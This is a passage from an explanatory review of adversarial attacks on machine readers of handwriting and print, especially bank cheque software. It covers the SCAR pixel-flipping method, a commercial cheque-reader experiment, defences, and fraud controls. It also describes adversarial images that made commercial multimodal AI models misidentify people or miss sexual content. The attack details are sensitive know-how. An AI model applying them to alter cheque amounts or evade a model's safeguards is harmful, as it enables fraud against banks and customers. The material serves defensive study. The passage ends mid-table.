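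An attacker also can't change a pixel gradually and watch how the score responds, because each pixel is either black or white. There are about 35 million billion ways to choose seven pixels out of 784, far too many to try. *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (Balkanski, Chase and colleagues, 2020) presents SCAR, a method that chooses one pixel at a time. It tests flipping individual pixels, keeps the flip that most reduces the score of the correct answer, and repeats until the answer changes. Even if it tested every pixel in every round, seven flips would take at most 5,488 tests.

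Because a black dot in the middle of white paper would stand out, SCAR flips only pixels on the edge of a stroke, meaning those with at least one neighbour of the opposite colour. The result looks like a slightly uneven pen line. To save time, SCAR first tests pixels next to its last flip and pixels that had a large effect in the previous round, because these are the most likely to work.

Here is a toy 7, with black pixels shown as # and white ones as dots. The letters mark four pixels on the edge of a stroke. A and B are black, and C and D are white.

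```
. . . . . . . . . .
. A # # # # # # . .
. B # # # # # # . .
. . . . . D # # . .
. . . . C # # . . .
. . . . # # . . . .
. . . # # . . . . .
. . . # # . . . . .
. . . . . . . . . .
```

Suppose the classifier starts with a score of 0.96 for 7. The table shows the score after each possible flip. The scores are invented, and a real search would test more than four pixels.

| Round | Flip A | Flip B | Flip C | Flip D | Flip kept |
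|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.98 | A |
| 2 | – | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.90 | B |
| 3 | – | – | 0.38 | 0.70 | C |

After three flips, the score for 7 is 0.38 and the score for 1 is 0.55, so the machine reads the digit as a 1. A person sees a 7 with a slightly shorter bar and a small bump on its stem. Flipping D would have raised the score for 7 in every round, which is why random flips are a poor way to attack.

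A system with a threshold of 0.90 would reject this image. To cause a misread, the attacker would have to keep flipping pixels until the score for 1 reached that threshold, and each extra flip makes the damage easier to see. Balkanski and colleagues counted an attack as successful as soon as the top answer changed, so their results on research models include images that a working system might send to a person.

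### SCAR's results on research models

The main experiment used 100 black-and-white MNIST digits, ten of each kind, and a convolutional network with 99.0% accuracy. A simpler version of SCAR without the rule about edges made the network misread 80% of the digits by flipping at most seven of each image's 784 pixels. The full method needed slightly more flips but far fewer tests, and it eventually succeeded on nearly all the digits. A method that tried pixels in random order succeeded on only about 40%.

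Seven pixels out of 784 is less than 1% of the image, but most of an MNIST image is blank. If a digit has 100 black pixels, seven flips equal 7% of its ink. The researchers capped the flips at a fifth of the ink, or 20 pixels for such a digit.

Büchel, Lenz and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Spiking Convolutional Neural Networks for Event-based Vision*, rebuilt SCAR from its published description and confirmed that it succeeded on every digit, with a median of 1,175 tests per digit. With a method of their own, they also noticed that some flips closed the upper left part of a 7, so that people would read it as a 9 as well. In an image of 28 by 28 pixels, a few flips can turn one digit into another. The number of flipped pixels is therefore not enough to tell whether an image would still pass a human check, and some of the successes in such tests are closer to forgery.

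Real amounts have several digits, so Balkanski and colleagues also trained a network on a collection of 5,793 images of two- to eight-digit numbers from Uruguayan bank cheques. The results were similar to those for single digits. Random flips did even worse, succeeding less than 20% of the time, because they were scattered over different digits, while SCAR could concentrate on one. The network was much weaker than Hochuli and colleagues' Yolo reader, since it read only 85.7% of the strings correctly before any attack. The attack was also untargeted, so any misreading counted as a success, whether the amount became lower or higher.

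Printed text can also be misread, even though every copy of a letter looks the same. The researchers attacked version 4.1.1 of Tesseract, a popular open-source text reader, using 100 printed English words of four letters. They counted only attacks that produced another word in the dictionary. Flipping a single pixel was enough for about half the words. The attack failed completely on some of the others, perhaps because changing one letter of a word often produces nonsense. Changing a digit in an amount of money still produces a valid amount.

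These results are from 2020 and apply to the machine readers of that time. The same researchers also tested commercial cheque software, which was much harder to fool because it reads the amount twice.

They also proved that black-and-white images are not hopeless in principle. For images with *d* pixels and *m* possible answers, there is a simple classifier for which at least one image of each kind keeps its answer after

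d/4 − √(2d × ln m)/2

flips, whichever pixels the attacker chooses. For 784 pixels and ten answers, that is about 166 flips. The proof doesn't provide a classifier that can read handwriting, and it covers only the most robust image of each kind. It does mean that no attack can promise to succeed with a few flips against every possible classifier. The weakness found in the experiments comes from the classifiers that ordinary training produces.

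### Why whole lines are harder to alter

Tesseract and many other modern text-recognition programs process a whole line at once. Song and Shmatikov (2018) found in *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* that this makes a targeted attack harder. To change 7410 into 1410, the attacker has to make the program misread the 7 as a 1, still read the other three digits correctly, and neither add nor drop a digit. Pasting in an altered digit that worked elsewhere usually fails, because how the program reads each character depends on its neighbours.

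An attacker with full knowledge of the model could still make it misread a number. Song and Shmatikov made a licence-plate reader return YPF-881 for the plate YRE-991, changing four of the six characters. They also altered dates, times, numbers and addresses in images of printed emails so that Tesseract returned the values they had chosen. Their method required Tesseract's parameters, which are public, but the makers of commercial readers rarely publish theirs.

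### Newer readers

Two studies from 2026 tested attacks in which the attacker sees only the text that a reader returns, without any scores. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, attacked DeepSeek-OCR, a model that reads a whole page and generates the text piece by piece. They changed each pixel by up to about 3% of the range from black to white. After each attempt, they compared the returned text with the original to see which changes had an effect.

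In the formal runs, the untargeted attack failed to meet its goal on any of the nine pages. Attempts to insert chosen text also failed, and in those runs they did not change the output at all. On demonstration pages, the model sometimes made severe errors. One page that should have produced 7,775 characters produced 27,411, much of it the same passage repeated. On another, most of the text was missing, but the researchers' chosen phrase never appeared. A bank would probably notice either failure and reject the item.

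This was a small, unfinished pilot, so it is weak evidence that such readers are safe. The untargeted test counted as a success only if the new text had almost nothing in common with the original, but one wrong digit is enough to change an amount. The researchers allowed at most 181 attempts per page, while SCAR typically needed more than six times as many for one small digit, even with the help of scores.

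Salaun, Ayon and colleagues (2026), in *AIRRI*, had the more benign purpose of displaying university assignments that students could read but could not easily copy into a chatbot. They attacked selected lines of printed text and measured how many characters three readers then misread. The table gives the results for the most effective attack, ADBA, on the university assignments.

| Largest change per pixel | EasyOCR | Tesseract | GOT-OCR2 |
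|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4.4% | 4.7% | 19.8% |
| 6% | 4.3% | 4.4% | 19.8% |
| 13% | 6.3% | 6.7% | 21.4% |
| 25% | 49.8% | 48.6% | 57.9% |

Changes of up to 6% made almost no difference to EasyOCR and Tesseract, and changes of 13% made only a small one. At 25%, they misread about half the characters. GOT-OCR2, a newer model designed for full pages, did badly even with the smallest changes, probably because it was given single lines cut from a page. These results may help explain why Sun and colleagues had so little success with changes of 3%, although they used a different attack on a different reader.

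The attack in *AIRRI* was meant to garble the text, so even the largest changes don't show that an attacker could choose what the software returns. A bank could also easily reject a string of letters and symbols. But a number is harder to repair than a sentence. In a related test, the researchers spaced out the text and covered it with stripes, and EasyOCR got 56% of the characters wrong. ChatGPT could still use the result to do most of the assignments, but the other digits in an amount like 7?10 don't show what the missing one should be.

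Single-character readers have done much worse in recent tests. El Khayati and colleagues also attacked their four networks directly, without knowing how they worked. An attack called Pixle, which moves pixels around within the image, succeeded on at least 94% of the Arabic characters in seven of eight tests. In the eighth, it succeeded on only 11%, but it succeeded on every character when used against the same network on the other collection. The researchers describe the changes as almost imperceptible, but they don't report how large they were. Random noise caused misreadings of 52% to 96% of characters, whereas mild noise had no effect on the networks of Szegedy and colleagues. The noise in these tests must therefore have been fairly strong, or the networks unusually fragile.

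A system that classifies each digit with a small, ordinary network is therefore probably still vulnerable to someone who can edit the image and test it many times. Systems that read whole lines or pages appear harder to fool, particularly into a chosen misreading, but this evidence comes from few experiments, and an attack with more attempts or better information might do better. In all of these tests, the system received the altered image as a file. An attacker who has only the paper would have to make the changes in ink, and have them survive scanning.

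General-purpose multimodal models have a similar weakness, at least with pictures. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered images using only publicly available models, then showed them to commercial ones, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2. In hundreds of attempts to make six models misidentify people or overlook sexual content, success rates ranged from 22% to 100%. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) shows that an attacker who knows the part of the model that converts the picture into numbers can make the model describe a tank as an ambulance. Many products use the same few public versions of this part, so an attacker may know it fully even when the rest of the product is secret.

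Neither study tried to change a written number, which may be harder. An attacker who wants a model to mistake a tank for an ambulance succeeds if it answers "an ambulance", "a white ambulance" or "an emergency vehicle", but an attacker who wants a particular false amount needs one exact string of digits. But text does not have to be faint or messy to cause trouble for these models. *ArmorOCR* (2026) collected 383 images of text that people can read from its visual context, but that current multimodal models may misread, look for in the wrong place or miss altogether.

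## Do scanning, binarisation or hardened models prevent the attack?

Graese, Rozsa and Boult (2016) argued in *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks* that altered digits were harmless in practice. A number on paper has to go through a scanner and cleaning software before a machine reads it, and they found that these steps undo most alterations. They concluded that adversarial examples were "an academic curiosity, not a security threat" for reading text.

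### The 2016 experiment

The researchers attacked LeNet, a small convolutional network that read 98.96% of the MNIST test digits correctly. They used 10,000 digits altered with the gradient sign method and 10,000 altered with a variant that changes each pixel in proportion to its gradient. The network misread all 20,000 when the images were left untreated.

The researchers printed an image, scanned it and measured the damage. They then imitated that damage in software by shifting each digit sideways by one pixel, adding noise, blurring it slightly, and trimming the image to 27 by 27 pixels before stretching it back to 28 by 28. They also tried two common processing steps, binarisation and running the network on five slightly different crops of the image and adding up the scores.

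| Treatment | Unaltered digits read correctly | Gradient sign digits read correctly | Variant digits read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.96% | 0% | 0% |
| Noise | 98.95% | 28.41% | 57.84% |
| Blur | 98.70% | 58.60% | 64.77% |
| One-pixel shift | 94.95% | 65.29% | 68.26% |
| Trim and stretch | 98.35% | 78.28% | 76.16% |
| All four distortions | 97.66% | 79.68% | 71.29% |
| Five crops | 98.67% | 90.94% | 81.66% |
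| Binarisation | 98.76% | 99.24% | 99.24% |

Shifting the digit by one pixel greatly weakens the attack because the attack tailors each change to a particular pixel. Once the digit moves, the changes fall on the wrong pixels and their effects largely cancel out, like those of random changes.

The test also favoured the defence because it strengthened the gradient sign attack only until the network's answer changed. Each altered digit therefore ended up just across the border between two answers, where a small disturbance can push it back. Stronger alterations would probably have survived more often. Even these weak ones caused a misread in one digit out of five after the simulated scan, which is far too many for a bank.

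Binarisation worked much better because rounding each pixel to black or white removes most faint changes. Only the grey pixels along the edges of strokes are close enough to the cut-off for such a change to matter.

### Why binarisation is not enough

Both attacks in the 2016 experiment make small changes in brightness, whereas SCAR, a later attack, flips pixels between black and white. SCAR's output is already black and white, so binarising it has no effect.

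Binarisation is a good defence against faint alterations but does little to stop an attack that flips a few pixels. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, tested an ordinary network and one that binarises its input. A change of 0.08 per pixel was enough to mislead the ordinary network on half the digits, compared with 0.34 for the binarising network. When the attack could change a few pixels completely, it typically needed to change 9 for the ordinary network and 11 for the binarising one.

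Graese and colleagues also noted an important exception to their argument, which is that scanning offers no protection if the attacker can give the machine an image file directly. One of their examples is a person trying to change the amount deposited into their own account. In mobile deposit, the customer controls the phone that takes the photograph, whereas the operator controls the scanner on a sorting line or in an exam office.

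### Surviving paper, camera and compression

Where the operator controls the scanner, part of the 2016 argument still holds, even for flipped pixels. At 200 dots per inch, one pixel covers about an eighth of a millimetre of paper. If somebody puts a speck of ink that size on blank paper and the scanner's grid is offset from it by half a pixel in both directions, the speck darkens four pixels by a quarter each. Binarisation with a cut-off of one half then turns all four white, and the speck disappears. A larger speck would survive, but a person would be more likely to notice it. Image compression can cause further losses, because common formats discard fine detail to save space.

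An attacker can allow for some of this damage in advance. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) printed altered photographs on an office printer and took pictures of the prints with a phone in normal indoor light. Some of the alterations still worked. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) designed alterations to work across a range of viewpoints and camera noise, including on solid objects.

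*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) uses a colour laser printer and an iPhone to compare ordinary gradient-based alterations with ones that account for the effects of printing and photography. Printing destroyed the ordinary alterations, and the classifier recognised the pictures correctly. The alterations that accounted for these effects reduced accuracy to zero in many cases. They worked poorly on the original image files, so an attack that succeeds on paper can appear to fail when tested digitally.

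All three papers used pictures of objects. The small oval bubble that a voter fills in on a ballot is more like a digit on a form. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) considered a dishonest or hacked printing company printing bubbles that look empty but that a machine counts as filled. They altered 500 blank bubbles for each of six research models, printed them on an office laser printer and scanned them at 200 dots per inch. The table shows the results for changes of up to 6% of the brightness range, which they judged invisible on paper.

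| Model | Altered bubbles misread as image files | Altered bubbles misread after printing and scanning |
|---|---|---|
| SVM | 100% | 100% |
| CaiT (a transformer) | 100% | 86.4% |
| Twins (a transformer) | 100% | 15.6% |
| ResNet-20 (a convolutional network) | 100% | 3.8% |
| Three-layer CNN | 100% | 0% |
| VGG-16 (a convolutional network) | 100% | 0% |

Printing and scanning protected two models completely and one not at all, although the SVM also misread 15% of the unaltered bubbles after printing. The results on image files did not predict these differences. Much of the protection came from the printer, which cannot print grey and imitates it with patterns of black dots. The alterations were not designed for this or for the software that cleaned up the scans, so an attacker who accounted for both might do better.

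In other ways, the test made the attack easier. The attacker knew every parameter of the model, had a printer and needed to change only a yes-or-no answer. Someone altering a handwritten amount with a pen has much less control over where the ink goes, and for a targeted misreading they must make the model read one particular digit out of ten.

### Training a network on altered digits

Another defence is to change the reader itself. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a network on altered digits, a method called adversarial training. Ordinary training looks for parameters *θ* that make the average loss *J* small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make the loss small even after the worst alteration *δ* that the attacker is allowed to make:

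min over *θ* of the average of [ max over *δ* of *J*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

Before each adjustment to the network, the software uses 40 small steps of projected gradient descent to search for a damaging alteration, *δ*, of each training digit. The alteration may not change any pixel by more than *ε*, which was 0.3 in this case. The software then adjusts the network's parameters so that it reads the altered digits correctly.

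An ordinary network of the same design read 99.2% of unaltered digits correctly, but only 6.4% after a one-step attack at *ε* = 0.3. The hardened network read 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly, and 89.3% under the strongest attack, which took 100 steps from each of 20 starting points. Its accuracy stayed above 95% against attacks prepared on other networks, which is encouraging because an attacker rarely has the parameters of a commercial reader.

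A number with several digits gives the attacker more chances. If the strongest attack fails on each digit with probability 0.893, independently of the others, it fails on all five digits of an amount with probability 0.893⁵, or 57%. An attacker who can choose which digit to alter would therefore cause a misreading in 43% of five-digit amounts, though not necessarily the misreading they want.

The researchers found that the hardened network's first layer used only three of its 32 filters. Each of the three compared pixels with a cut-off, so training had produced something very like binarisation. They copied this and the network's other visible features by hand, but a standard attack fooled the resulting networks on every test digit.

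The protection was also narrow. Accuracy dropped sharply when the changes slightly exceeded 0.3. Training against small changes to every pixel had also made the network more vulnerable to large changes to a few pixels. Schott and colleagues found that completely changing four pixels was typically enough to make the hardened network misread a digit, compared with nine for an ordinary network.

### A reader that redraws the digit

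Schott and colleagues proposed a different design, called analysis by synthesis (ABS). It has ten models, each trained to draw one digit. Each model generates the closest drawing it can to the image being read, and the system picks the digit whose drawing matches best, allowing for how unusual that drawing is. A 7 with a few odd pixels still looks more like a drawn 7 than a drawn 1, so changing the answer should take a larger alteration.

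The table gives the typical (median) change needed to cause a misread with the best attack the researchers found. A better attack could lower any of these figures.

| Reader | Unaltered digits read correctly | Change needed if every pixel may change | Pixels needed if each may change completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 0.08 | 9 |
| Network with binarisation | 98.5% | 0.34 | 11 |
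| Adversarially trained network | 98.8% | 0.34 | 4 |
| ABS | 99.0% | 0.23 | 22 |
| ABS with binarisation | 99.0% | 0.44 | 36 |

Many of the images that misled ABS would also make a person hesitate, because they looked like something between two digits. ABS also gave meaningless patterns low confidence scores, so a threshold could reject them. The ordinary and adversarially trained networks gave some of these patterns scores above 0.9.

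ABS was slow, however. For every image it read, each of the ten models tried 8,000 random drawings and then refined the best one in 50 steps. It also performed poorly on harder images, reaching only 54% accuracy in a preliminary test on small colour photographs.

A weak test attack can also make a defence look better than it is. Mahmood and colleagues saw this problem with their ballot models, which had no defence. Under a standard attack, ResNet-20 still classified 64% of bubbles correctly when the attacker could set every pixel to any value. That figure can't be a valid measure of robustness, because such an attacker could replace a blank bubble with a filled one. The model's scores were so extreme that the computer rounded them to exactly 1 and 0, which made the gradient zero and gave the attack no direction in which to change the pixels. With a different loss function, the attack reduced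 accuracy to zero even at the smallest change tested.

### Ignoring changes that matter

A hardened model can also become too resistant to change. If somebody adds enough ink to turn a 3 into a 5, the model should read a 5 but may still read a 3. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reported this problem in hardened MNIST models. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues tested it with 40 human readers in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020).

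Tramèr and colleagues took 100 test digits and looked for the smallest change that would turn each into a different digit. Their software found a similar-looking training image of another digit, lined the two up and copied over parts of the difference. In 55 cases, at least 70% of the people asked agreed on a new digit. The successful changes typically altered 25 pixels.

An ordinary network gave the same answer as the people on 80% of the digits that had changed. ABS matched them on 58%, and ABS with binarisation on 47%. It had typically taken 36 changed pixels to make the binarised version give a wrong answer, more than it usually took to change what people saw. Some of its apparent strength therefore came from keeping the same answer when the answer should have changed.

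Even a mathematical guarantee doesn't prevent the attack. Researchers tested a network with a proof that, for at least 87% of the MNIST test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could cause a wrong answer. The proof is correct, but it assumes that such changes never alter the right answer. On 50 digits that a researcher had altered by hand within that limit, the network agreed with people only 12% of the time.

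The number of pixels changed, or the change in brightness, is a poor guide to whether a digit has become a different one. Changing 25 pixels can turn a 3 into a 5 if they are in the right place, but 25 scattered specks leave it a 3. A model that withstands every change of that size will misread the 5, and one that responds to every such change will misread the speckled 3. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits brought the models closer to human judgement, but those hardened against large changes still did worse than an undefended network.

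A payer could in principle exploit an over-hardened reader by writing a digit on a cheque that the payee reads as a 5 and the machine reads as a 3. The amount in words would usually expose the difference.

### What the theorems guarantee

Balkanski and colleagues proved two theorems about classifiers that withstand many flipped pixels. They sound reassuring, but neither applies to handwriting.

The first guarantee covers 165 whole pixel flips (the exact result is 165.96) for images with 784 pixels and ten possible answers. The proof uses ten random black-and-white patterns, one for each digit. For each pattern, the classifier adds a point for every pixel that matches the image and subtracts one for every pixel that doesn't, then picks the digit whose pattern has the highest score.

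An image identical to one of the ten patterns scores 784 on that pattern. Two random patterns match on about half their pixels, so its scores on the other nine should be near zero, and the proof shows that some set of ten patterns keeps them all below about 120. The gap is then at least 664 points. Flipping a pixel can take two points from the right pattern and add two to a wrong one, which narrows the gap by four, so closing it takes about 664 ÷ 4 = 166 flips.

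The image that resists so well is a random pattern, like the static on an old television. Nobody would recognise it as a digit.

The second theorem covers images chosen at random, but its classifier has only two possible answers and essentially checks whether more than half the pixels are white. The theorem guarantees that a random image withstands at least √*d*/8 flips on average, where *d* is the number of pixels. For 784 pixels, that is 3.5. The true average for this classifier is about 11, because the number of white pixels in a random image typically differs from half by about that much. Some images are so close to half white that a single flip changes the answer.

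No reader of real handwriting should withstand 165 pixel flips anyway, because if a digit has 100 black pixels, that is enough to erase it and start drawing another. The results of Tramèr and colleagues suggest a practical limit of roughly 25 well-placed flips for many MNIST digits, because beyond that the digit itself has changed. A real cheque image has more pixels per digit, so the limit would be higher, but there is always some limit.

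### Hardened readers in 2025 and 2026

These defences for digits date from 2017 to 2020, and recent work on handwriting has focused on attacks. El Khayati and colleagues, who attacked systems that read Arabic characters in 2026, left adversarial training, random changes to the input and noise removal for future study. Hummel and colleagues also listed the effects of preprocessing and model choice among the open questions. It is unclear whether commercial systems that read mail, exams or cheques use hardened models.

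Hardened models still differ from people in how they classify photographs. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images. For each image, two hardened classifiers gave different answers, such as a lion and a race car, and sixty people chose between such pairs of answers. Each of the four classifiers agreed with individual people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time.

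That result is weaker evidence against hardened models than it seems. The two classifiers always gave opposite answers, so each person's choice had to match exactly one of them, and their average agreement with people had to be 50%. Seventeen other hardened models provide a better test because the researchers had not used them to create the disagreements. On the same images, these models agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Digits are simpler than photographs and have only ten possible answers, so the gap could be smaller for a hardened digit reader.

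## Has anyone fooled the software that banks use?

Yes, Balkanski and colleagues, who developed the pixel-flipping method SCAR, did so in one published experiment. For their 2020 paper, they licensed cheque-reading software from companies that supply most of the major US banks. They altered images of 111 cheques, trying to make the software return the same wrong amount for both the figures and the words. This worked on 19 cheques, or 17.1%.

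With only 111 cheques, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 25% (a 95% confidence interval). That range holds only if the cheques were typical, which is hard to judge because the paper doesn't describe who wrote them. The paper also gives one overall result without naming any product, and some products may have been much easier to fool than others.

### The altered cheques

The paper's main example is a cheque for $401 that the software read as $701, with a confidence score of at least 0.80 for both the figures and the words. An appendix shows three more:

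| Amount written | Amount read | Change in figures | Change in words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $401 | $701 | 4 to 7 | four to seven | +$300 |
| $562 | $862 | 5 to 8 | five to eight | +$300 |
| $72 | $92 | 7 to 9 | seventy to ninety | +$20 |
| $2 | $3 | 2 to 3 | two to three | +$1 |

In all four cases, the first digit changed and the amount went up. The paper doesn't report how many of the other 15 went up. A lower amount also counted as a success, although a dishonest depositor would lose money on it.

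The researchers counted a misread as "high confidence" if both wrong amounts scored at least 50%, and they report that 76.5% of the successful attacks met this standard. That percentage doesn't match any whole number of cheques out of 19, since 14 would be 73.7% and 15 would be 78.9%. It does match 13 out of 17, so they may have left out two cheques, but they don't explain the difference. Either way, the attack produced a high-confidence misread on only about one in eight of the cheques tested.

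For these high-confidence successes, the paper gives the average number of pixels flipped and the average number of queries, meaning the number of times the researchers had the software read an image:

| | Figures | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels flipped | 11.77 | 14.85 |
| Queries | 1,615 | 8,757 |
| Queries per flipped pixel | 137 | 590 |

The images were 1,000 pixels wide, so a cheque of normal proportions would have about 450,000 pixels. The attack changed 27 of them. The words took more queries, probably because a line of handwriting has far more edge pixels to test than a three-digit number. The averages leave out the failed attacks and the successes with lower scores, so they don't show how much work the whole experiment took.

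### Why the cross-check helped but did not stop the attack

SCAR eventually fooled a research network on nearly all images of single digits, but it fooled the cheque software on only about one cheque in six. Changing the figures alone doesn't work, because a cheque goes to a person if its figures and words don't match. The software also reported scores for only a few likely amounts, and the list for the figures and the list for the words might have no wrong amount in common. Even in attacks that succeeded with high confidence, 84% of the queries were spent on the words.

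The cross-check may not explain the whole difference, because commercial software is probably harder to fool than a small research network even when it reads a single number. The paper doesn't report how often the attack fooled the figures reader by itself, which would have helped to separate the two effects.

In the earlier invented example, accidents produced matching wrong amounts on about 2 cheques in 10,000. In this experiment, the rate was about 1,700 in 10,000. An attacker can deliberately target both readers, and because the figures and words are in different places on the cheque, altering one need not affect the other. The attack only has to make the software read "four" as "seven", even if a person would still see "four".

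### Would it work on a real bank?

The researchers had several advantages that a depositor would not normally have. One was the confidence score, which guides the search for pixels to flip. A banking app normally tells the customer only whether it has accepted the deposit or needs a correction. In a small pilot without scores, Sun and colleagues failed to make a page reader produce the words they had chosen. They also warn that saving the image in a compressed format can erase the small differences their search depends on.

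Researchers were able to copy a spam filter from the security company Proofpoint because it added technical data to the emails it processed. They then found messages that evaded the copy and used them against the real filter. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, note that other parts of the email protection system still worked, so the overall risk stayed low.

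The number of attempts needed is an even bigger obstacle. A high-confidence success took about 10,400 queries on average for the two amounts together. If a bank let a customer submit ten images a day, submitting that many would take almost three years, and each would leave a record linked to the customer's account.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and asked how many queries their systems allow from outsiders:

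| Queries allowed | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| None | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | 15.6% |
| No answer | 19.1% |

At least 57% of the respondents' systems would therefore allow too few queries for the cheque attack, and at most 24% clearly might allow enough. The survey covered many industries, and a bank is unlikely to be among those that allow unlimited attempts. Of the 11 published black-box attacks that Grosse and colleagues used for comparison, ten needed no more than 1,000 queries. The cheque attack needs unusually many, so a limit on attempts should be an effective defence against it.

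That limit would offer less protection against somebody with their own copy of the software, as the researchers had. Vendors can reduce this risk by controlling who gets a copy and whether it displays scores. A change that worked on the attacker's copy would also have to work on the bank's version, which has its own settings. In tests by Szegedy and colleagues, most digits altered to fool one network failed to fool another, even though the two were similar.

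The bank's threshold also matters, and 50% is a very low one for paying a cheque. In the earlier example, a bank that spends $20 correcting an error would set its threshold above 98%. The $401 cheque scored above 80%, but the paper doesn't report how many of the 19 scored above 98%. It also isn't clear whether the software's scores are calibrated, so a bank might set a quite different threshold. Flipping more pixels might have raised the scores, but the damage would have been more visible.

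Finally, the researchers altered the images digitally. A bank's software may process an image heavily before reading it. *Check Image Analysis*, part of a Federal Reserve guide to cheque fraud published by FedPayments Improvement, describes adjusting the contrast and correcting distortion at this stage. Either step could move or erase a few carefully chosen pixels. The experiment therefore shows a weakness in the reading software, but not that anyone could have taken money from a bank.

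### What else could catch it?

Comparing the reading with the amount the customer typed catches many accidental misreads, but it is little help if the customer is lying. FedPayments Improvement's *Combating Deposit Fraud* recommends checking whether a deposit fits the customer's usual behaviour and comes from a familiar device. A device used with an unusually large number of accounts is one of its warning signs. None of these checks depends on reading the handwriting, so flipping pixels can't defeat them. They would work less well against a long-standing customer who makes one false deposit of an ordinary size.

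Protection also depends on how the customer pays in the cheque. According to FedPayments Improvement's *From Teller to Mobile*, spotting an altered cheque in a branch relies on the teller's training, while a cash machine may have limited ability to check the image on the spot. A teller who looks at the paper would see $401, even if the software reads a different amount.

A person who looks at the stored image should see the same thing. The reviewer only needs to notice that the cheque is for $401 and the bank recorded $701, without finding the altered pixels. For this reason, Raff and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of an AI system's decisions. If a bank checked 7,500 randomly chosen accepted cheques and found no such attacks, it could be 95% confident that they affected fewer than one in 2,500 accepted cheques.

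That number also helps a bank decide whether to buy a hardened reader, which usually makes more ordinary mistakes. Raff and colleagues provide a simple model for the decision. Let *A* be the ordinary reader's accuracy, *p* the share of items that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy lost by hardening. The model assumes that every attack fools the ordinary reader. If an attack costs the same as an ordinary error, hardening is worthwhile when

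*p* × *A* > *z*.

In their example, an ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, so a hardened model is worth having only if its accuracy is above 94.05%.

A fraudulent misread is likely to cost more than an accidental one, because the money may be gone before the bank notices. If it costs ten times as much, the left side of the formula is roughly ten times larger. With the *z* of 0.4% from the experiment by Madry and colleagues, about one cheque in 2,500 would then have to be an attack for hardening to pay for itself. This is a rough guide, since the accuracy figures are for single digits and the calculation ignores training, which Raff and colleagues say can require 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing.

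Random checks and limits on attempts are therefore likely to be better value than hardened models for most organisations. Raff and colleagues list banks among the exceptions that may need hardened models, because the potential reward makes attacks a constant threat. They also expect criminals to turn to adversarial attacks eventually, as easier methods stop working.

### Has anyone repeated it or used it to steal?

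No one seems to have published a replication of the cheque experiment. No vendor appears to have responded publicly, and it is unclear whether any fixed the weakness. The paper doesn't mention warning the vendors before publication. Without the names and versions of the products, outsiders can't repeat the test exactly or check whether newer versions are safer.

Later research has looked at related attacks but has not tested bank software. *Simple Transparent Adversarial Examples* (2021) suggests cheque scanners as a possible target for a different kind of attack, but does not show that the attack works on them. In *Vulnerability Analysis of Transformer-based Optical Character Recognition to Adversarial Attacks*, Beerens and Higham tested attacks on TrOCR, a research model for reading text. Some attacks aimed for a specific wrong reading and others for any wrong reading. They describe the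 vulnerability of such systems as "largely uncharted territory".

The original researchers had a commercial interest in the problem. All six worked for Robust Intelligence, which in February 2020, eight months before the paper, first applied to patent a way of detecting this kind of attack. *Detection and Mitigation of Cyber Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (Balkanski, Chase and colleagues, 2021) describes software that looks for signs that somebody has altered both amounts on a cheque and flags the image for review. The commercial interest doesn't make the 19 successes less real, but it is a reason to want an independent test before accepting the original paper's claim that the method is a powerful tool for financial fraud.

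There also seems to be no confirmed case of a criminal using such an attack on a cheque reader. Raff and colleagues reviewed eight well-known attacks on AI systems that others had described as practical or real, and none involved cheques. In the one large theft among them, thieves took $77 million from a Chinese government tax office by using stolen photographs and deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos) to get past a face-recognition check. The review drew mainly on a public list of incidents, so it would have missed any attacks that banks did not disclose.

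FedPayments Improvement's *Balancing the Risks and Benefits of Generative AI in Combating Check Fraud* lists three ways criminals use AI directly on cheques: altering images of stolen cheques, making counterfeits and forging signatures. It doesn't mention making the software misread an amount that a person would read correctly. This is only weak evidence that criminals don't do it, because the guide is about AI that generates text and images, whereas SCAR searches for pixels to flip.

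A bank could also mistake such an attack for an accident. Its records would show a $401 cheque paid as $701, and staff who corrected the amount would have little reason to examine the pixels.

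## What happens when one AI model reads both amounts on a cheque?

The cross-check between figures and words depends on two separate readers, which can return different amounts. A bank can now have one multimodal model read both amounts from the whole image instead. But such a model has learned that the two amounts normally agree, and it may use one to fill in the other. It can then report a match when the amounts differ, even if nobody has attacked the system.

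In *CARLAR Influence* (October 2026), Choi and colleagues at the American bank BNY measured how often this happens. They first noticed the problem in confidential banking work, then tested for it on public collections of cheques.

### How often the models reported a false match

The researchers tested GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet on cheques whose labels gave two different amounts. If a model returns equal amounts for such a cheque, it has got at least one wrong. The table shows how often each model did this when it saw the full image. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

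| Collection | Cheques | False matches, GPT-4.1 | False matches, Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
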